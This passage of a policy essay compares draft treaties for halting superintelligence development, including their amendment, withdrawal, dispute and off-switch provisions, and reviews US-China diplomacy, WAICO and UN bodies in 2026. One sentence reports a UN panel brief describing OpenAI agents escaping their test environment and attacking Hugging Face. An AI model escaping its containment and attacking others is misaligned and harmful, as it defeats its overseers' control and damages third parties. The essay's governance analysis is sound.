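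The first part of this reply is persuasive, but the articles do more than record what states would do anyway. Members also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action, so a country whose data centre had been bombed would have to accept its attacker's judgment of the strike until the council met. The legal basis is doubtful too. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far that lets a state strike first, and the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty its members sign. Countries outside the agreement have not consented to its terms either.

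### Amending the treaty and leaving it

Under MIRI's draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they do not vote and cannot ratify or reject the result. Two governments could therefore add new duties, or new subjects, to a treaty that binds perhaps 190 countries.

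The ISIA draft has the opposite fault of being too hard to amend. Any member may propose an amendment, but a third of the members must support considering it, and a single objection defeats it. If there were 190 members and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, it would pass about 15% of the time. This protects members, because the agency's purposes could hardly ever grow, but it would also make a serious mistake in the text very hard to correct. A council majority could still change the limits and definitions.

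Both drafts set the same terms for leaving. A member must give twelve months' notice, and the only reason it has to offer is its own judgement that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable every large chip cluster and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, it can still face protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

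These terms fix the main weakness of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left while keeping the material it had acquired as a member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for them. The terms also place the burden on the countries that create the danger, since the United States would give up an industry while a country with no large clusters would give up nothing. But a country that depended on AI for its hospitals and banks could not credibly threaten to leave a bad council.

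The terms would be hardest to enforce against a country that had decided to race. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal and kept its chips, the other countries could respond only with sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or chips that would stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. They left these out to keep the draft's deterrents minimal.

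### A treaty without an agency, and an agency with off-switches

An earlier draft avoided most of these arguments by leaving the institution to be negotiated later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, with national regulation of anything above 10²¹. Each state would enforce the ban at home, test its ability to halt a training run in an emergency, and report suspected violations elsewhere to the UN Security Council. Members would negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that would verify compliance, adjust the limits and perhaps eventually lift the ban. They would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose, and could leave with six months' notice.

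The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so any two countries could have started it. It included no enforcement agency, which meant there was no new power to abuse, but only the Security Council could stop a violator, and the countries most likely to build superintelligence have vetoes there. The two later drafts are largely attempts to add that agency.

A different idea, multi-sovereign deterrence, would create a much stronger agency but give states the means to halt it. The agency, modelled partly on the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community, would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Each site would have remote off-switches that a large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use without the agency's consent. As a last resort, a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site. The sites would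 be far from cities so that such an attack would kill few people.

In a body of 40 members, any 12 could switch off the machines, so neither the other 28 nor the body's own officials could shield a dangerous project. Of these designs, only this one would let members physically stop the body if it ignored its own rules. But the same 12 could also threaten a shutdown to win concessions, as with the kill switches in Forethought's plan. Raising the threshold would make such threats harder, but it would also make a corrupt body easier to protect.

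If a hostile host government disabled the switches, only the few countries with long-range missiles could still check the body, and using them could start a war. The switches also don't help if the body is too restrictive, because a minority can stop the machines but cannot order the body to start them.

### One disputed order

To see the differences, suppose Brazil has permission for a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 H100s, which would take about six days. On the third day, the technical body sees signs that the model is becoming good at breaking into computer networks and orders Brazil to pause. Brazil replies that the order is a pretext to protect foreign companies.

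Under both the MIRI and ISIA drafts, the pause starts immediately and lasts until the technical staff consider it safe to continue. That is sensible while the facts are unclear, since a delay costs Brazil money and a dangerous model might do far more harm. But neither draft limits how long the pause can last or requires the staff to give Brazil their evidence.

Brazil could then use the dispute procedure. A member must acknowledge a complaint against it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Brazil's complaint is against the technical body, which has no deadline to reply, and the council has no deadline to rule on any complaint.

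The drafts differ on who decides next. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto the order, so Brazil would need the support of only one of them. A country with neither's support would have to wait for as long as the technical body chose. The evidence about the model might hardly matter. Under the ISIA draft, Brazil would have to persuade a majority of the council. If it held a seat, it could vote on its own case, because no rule excludes interested parties. The only appeal the ISIA draft mentions is against excessive delay in approving a run. That appeal goes either to the Director-General, whose staff caused the delay, or to the council.

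The result is quite different if the run is American. Under MIRI's draft, the United States could veto the pause within minutes and continue the run. China could ask the council to find a violation, but the United States would block that too. China's mildest response would be to refuse permission for later American runs, which might well be enough in a commercial dispute. If Chinese leaders believed this particular model was dangerous, refusing later runs would not help, and only the measures in Article XII would remain. Under the ISIA draft, eight votes could uphold the pause against American opposition and call for sanctions if the United States ignored it, but other countries might not impose them.

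Under Miotti's treaty, Brazil's regulator would handle the whole case, because the run is below 10²⁴ operations and no international official could order a pause. Under multi-sovereign deterrence, 12 of the 40 members could stop the run remotely, perhaps within minutes. Brazil would then have to persuade those members or the central body, and again no judge would hear the case.

### Courts, other states and an end date

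The clearest omission is an independent court. Both drafts model their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but leave out its provision encouraging members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. MIRI suggests that the Executive Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator, but a council of two members cannot be neutral when one of them is a party to the dispute.

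Review by a court need not delay an urgent pause, although the need for speed is the best argument against having one. An order to pause could stay in force while a standing panel of judges examined the evidence in private and ruled within, for example, ten days. A mistaken order would then delay Brazil by ten days, and reviewing a justified one would put nobody in extra danger. Researchers and companies need such a panel even more than governments do. Their own country's courts might review a fine for illegal research, but the international body decides which research is illegal, and a scientist may only ask it to clarify or change the boundary.

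Countries other than the United States and China have very little say under MIRI's draft. The Council may invite them to discussions, and each can send a representative to the division that classifies research. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would not formally be a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. They leave the Council's final membership to negotiation, because powerful states will join only on terms that suit them. This is realistic, but it does not explain why other countries should have no vote on amendments. Letting them delay an amendment for a few months would not slow an emergency response, since the Director-General could still change the limits for 30 days.

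Scher and colleagues accept that governments could use central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers to oppress people. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the system more open. If their forecast is right, even a badly governed ban could be safer than no ban. But they compare the ban only with having no agreement, so their argument is not a reason to leave out a court or a wider vote.

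Both drafts last indefinitely. The commentary on MIRI's draft lists conditions that might justify lifting the ban, including several years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them and broad agreement among experts that the methods work, but the articles contain none of these conditions. Ending the ban would require an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep it in force alone, just as a single veto could prolong the sanctions on Iraq. Under the ISIA draft, any single member could keep the ban in force, though a council majority could raise the limits so far that the ban had little effect.

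Scher and colleagues chose a long halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Five years might be too few, and leaders could always agree to end the halt sooner. A fixed end date for the training limits could restart the race, but this reasoning does not apply to all the other powers. The right to place foreign auditors inside research organisations, or to interview scientists about their work, could expire every few years unless members renewed it, while the training limits stayed in force.

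## Would the United States and China accept such a body?

By early December 2026 neither government had agreed to let an international body restrain its AI developers. American officials reject the idea in principle. China has founded an international organisation for AI, but the organisation has no power to stop anyone from developing AI. So far the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents.

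### What a leader gains by binding itself

A powerful state gives up some freedom when it joins such a body, so it needs something in return. The obvious gain is that the rules also bind its rivals. The state also avoids some of the expense and danger of racing, which are high even for the side that is ahead. If it expects its lead to shrink, it can write rules that suit it while others still need its consent, as the United States did with Intelsat.

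Suppose the United States and China can either race for a prize worth 100 points or agree to share it. A race has a 1% chance of ending in a disaster in which each loses 500 points. Otherwise, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%. Racing is then worth about 74 points to the United States (0.99 × 80 − 5) and about 15 to China. Together that is 89 points, compared with 100 if they share, so an agreement giving the United States anything from 75 to 85 points and China the rest would leave both better off.

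The bargain can fail if the two countries disagree about who is winning. In this table, China puts its own chance of winning at 40%, while the United States still puts its own at 80%.

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | 35 | 109 |
| 2% | 68 | 29 | 98 |
| 10% | 22 | −14 | 8 |

An agreement has only 100 points to share, so if both sides put the risk at 1%, no division satisfies both. Above about 1.8%, some division would satisfy both, and at 10% even an equal split is far better for each side than racing. On these numbers, persuading both governments that the danger is real would do more for an agreement than settling who is ahead.

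The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. He also noted that a state can demand a new division when the balance of power shifts in its favor, a problem the table leaves out. If restraint helped China close the gap, the United States could not count on keeping its 75 points.

### The settlement of 1945

The best-known account of self-binding is G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war is unusually powerful but knows that its advantage will not last. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions. Ikenberry argues that building institutions can be the best choice. The winner accepts limits on how it uses its power, weaker states accept its leadership in return, and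 the rules keep favouring the winner after its lead has shrunk. He thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly than other states, because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

Realist critics such as Randall Schweller reply that the institutions restrained the weak much more than the strong, and that fear of the Soviet Union held the Western allies together. The United States has ignored institutions it helped create when they got in the way. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended the monetary system Washington had designed, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. It did comply in December 2003, when President George W. Bush withdrew steel tariffs after losing a case at the WTO. But the European Union was about to retaliate, so the ruling may have mattered mainly because it made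 that retaliation lawful.

Even if Ikenberry is right about 1945, his argument applies only partly to AI. The states that accepted American leadership were weaker allies and defeated enemies. The Soviet Union, the one serious rival, rejected the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy and stayed out of most of the other postwar arrangements. The end of a war also makes clear who won, whereas a country that leads in AI cannot tell whether it has won or is about to be overtaken. His theory therefore supports an American-led coalition more than a body that the United States and China would run together.

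### What Washington and Beijing have said

Before his summit with Xi Jinping at the White House in late September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

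Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name does not mean the two governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

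Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government in the top row of the table would reason the same way.

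Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither side can hold the other to a definition of "major" or "involved". Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and a government that thinks it can keep its lead this way needs an agreement less.

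The United States explicitly opposes a global body. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China as taking the opposite position at the same meeting. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" in a speech in Shenzhen. (Bloomberg's report of the speech has "robust" instead of "globalist".) Trump also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch.

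Chinese officials speak much more warmly of international governance, but they give up little by doing so. In the example above, the country that is behind prefers an agreement at almost any level of risk, since it has less to lose by stopping. China has also not offered to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

Still, rivals have started with more limited agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and accepted their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments shortly before the hotline agreement. They also checked those early agreements with their own sensors and satellites, and no international body judged whether either had cheated.

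### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi presented it as China's answer to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On 6 November, China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement, making China the first country to do so. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reports.

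The founding agreement gives the organisation very little power. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI. It is to train people, encourage open-source software, bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, and match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them (Magliveras, 2026). None of these functions involves inspecting a data centre or penalising a member. Magliveras, a professor of international law, speculates that the organisation might eventually produce binding norms without a further treaty, though a government that disliked them could leave with a year's notice.

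All members sit in its Council, which must try to reach consensus but, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 of those could pass a decision, fewer than half the membership. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and if no other country joined, two of the three members could pass any decision.

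China has no veto under these rules. That looks like the restraint Ikenberry describes, in which a leading state accepts one vote among many to win over weaker ones. But China gives up little, since the organisation cannot limit what Chinese companies or the Chinese army build. China's influence is more likely to come from being host, founder and main supplier of the technology.

Donors might also influence the organisation. Members pay according to the classes the Universal Postal Union uses to divide its own costs, but companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the contributions do not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that harmonises the standards it has to meet.

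### The UN panel and the September call

The United Nations General Assembly set up two institutions for AI in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

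The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It is meant to publish a yearly report that informs governments without telling them what to do. It also publishes shorter briefs, including one in September that described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face that July. A panel that can establish what happened in such a case, and that both Washington and Beijing believe, would be useful to any later inspectorate. It would help with the disagreement about danger in the table, but not the one about who is ahead.

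The draft terms in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, and WAICO has the same limit. None of the three can therefore examine military projects, which are the ones a rival would fear most.

The most ambitious request from governments came on 21 September, when leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to submit to testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

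This would be a forum with a standard-setter and perhaps an inspectorate. The leaders did not mention penalties, and the word "explore" does not commit them to act.

The signatories include Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed, so the appeal lacks the United States and China, the two countries leading the AI race. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either. Because the Netherlands and Germany control parts of the chip supply chain, the signatories have more leverage than their number of AI laboratories suggests.

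### Companies that ask for a slower pace

Some of the people running the race also say they want it to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in an essay that Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes at length. He wrote that he had hoped companies would compete to be safest, but had become convinced this was not enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a rival company or country could pull ahead.

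In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD complains that the chief executives who addressed the Security Council want a pause while they rush to build more powerful systems. That may be hypocrisy, but a sincere player in a prisoner's dilemma would also race as long as the others did and ask for a rule that would stop everyone, so the companies' behaviour can't show whether they are sincere.

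People have long suspected that companies welcome rules that hurt their competitors more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. If the tests and audits for a new model cost $100 million, a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million could not afford them. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare the start-up. But a freeze at today's level would keep the current leaders ahead, and customers would continue paying for their existing models.

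The better test is whether a company supports limits that would hurt its business, such as a ceiling that would rule out its next model or inspectors with access to its laboratories. A strict limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty is hard to explain as a plot by incumbents, because it would ban nearly everything they plan to build.

Governments outside the race have the same worry about countries, because a limit on AI could preserve an American and Chinese lead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let five states keep their weapons and asked everyone else to give up the option. This worry helps explain why an organisation that promises training and access attracted 38 founding members within four months. The leaders who signed the September appeal seem to have seen the problem, since they want oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

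### Start weak, or start with a ban?

People who favor starting with a weak body point to the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members only to cooperation and research. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and its members then tightened them repeatedly. World trade rules developed in the same way but more slowly, from a provisional agreement in 1947 to the WTO and its binding rulings in 1995. Governments can join a weak body without much fear, and its staff and routines are then in place when an accident makes stronger action popular. Such a body can also be quick to create. Governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, according to an article in IPS Journal. Trager's proposed standards body for AI depends on being quick to set up.

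The opposing argument is that a weak body can take the place of a strong one. Governments can point to it when voters demand action and send it awkward proposals to discuss. Something like this happened at the Security Council in September, when many members said the Council should not intrude on other UN bodies already working on AI, though none of those bodies can restrain anyone. Early rules are also hard to change. The members of the 1992 UN climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so more than thirty years later they still make nearly all their decisions by consensus, which lets a few oil exporters delay the others.

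George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested a different order in 1998, in which the keenest states found an organisation and admit others later. They argued that this achieves deeper cooperation, because a body that includes everyone from the start has to suit its most reluctant members. On that view, the 20 countries of the September appeal should write strict rules for themselves and let others apply to join. This is a sensible way to protect a commons, but it has a drawback in a race, because the most reluctant states are the ones that are racing.

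The larger difficulty with gradual methods is that they are slow. The IAEA was forty years old before its members approved wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and the trade system took nearly half a century to acquire its appeals court. Coxon thinks the danger from AI could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028. The ozone treaty grew strong within five years, but the science was becoming clearer, the substitutes were affordable, and no government expected refrigerants to give it global dominance.

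In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) draw encouragement from earlier agreements, arguing that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from 2010 to 2018.

Bitter rivals can cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, though both kept their own nuclear weapons. Governments must report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, but it cannot send investigators into a country without permission. The ban on chemical weapons is the closest match to what an AI treaty would need, because the strongest states gave up the weapon too. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile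 in 2023. But its generals had come to think that chemical weapons were of little use to them, and neither Washington nor Beijing thinks that about AI.

Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 draft treaty proposed a global limit on compute, wants to start with a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. There is a good case for starting with a ban. It is easier to define than safe development, because nobody has to agree on a safety test first, and easier to accept before anyone is close to winning the race. Robinson has moved in the same direction, saying in November that AI had gone far enough and that governments should pause it (The Journal, *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*).

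Even a ban would need an institution to carry out inspections. The leading country would also have to give up the most, so it would have to be convinced of the danger already. Trump wants no new limits while the United States is ahead, so for now a ban looks less likely than a modest agreement, though a bad enough accident could quickly reverse that.

### Two rival blocs

If neither power will join the other's institution, the world may end up with two. China already has WAICO, and the United States and its allies could build a coalition around their control of chips. Each bloc would write its own standards, and a developer or a poorer country could choose the more lenient set. Members might also treat restraint as disloyal, because slowing down would help the other side. Forethought's proposed AGI project is meant to avoid this by offering benefits to outsiders, but China would have to trust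 that promise even though the United States held most of the project's votes.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the September appeal, so the two groups are not yet separate. Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the appeal is open to leaders of other countries. Governments that want the United States and China in one system could therefore still try to connect WAICO and the appeal.

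Blocs can also make a bargain simpler, since two parties have fewer details to settle than 190 countries. In the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted equal limits, including 20,000 tanks each, and let the other side's inspectors count them. Each alliance divided its total among its members. The inspections worked, and governments destroyed tens of thousands of weapons. But the Soviet Union signed when its economy was failing and its allies were leaving it, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year. China is in a far stronger position than the Soviet Union was then, and the United States believes it is winning the current race.
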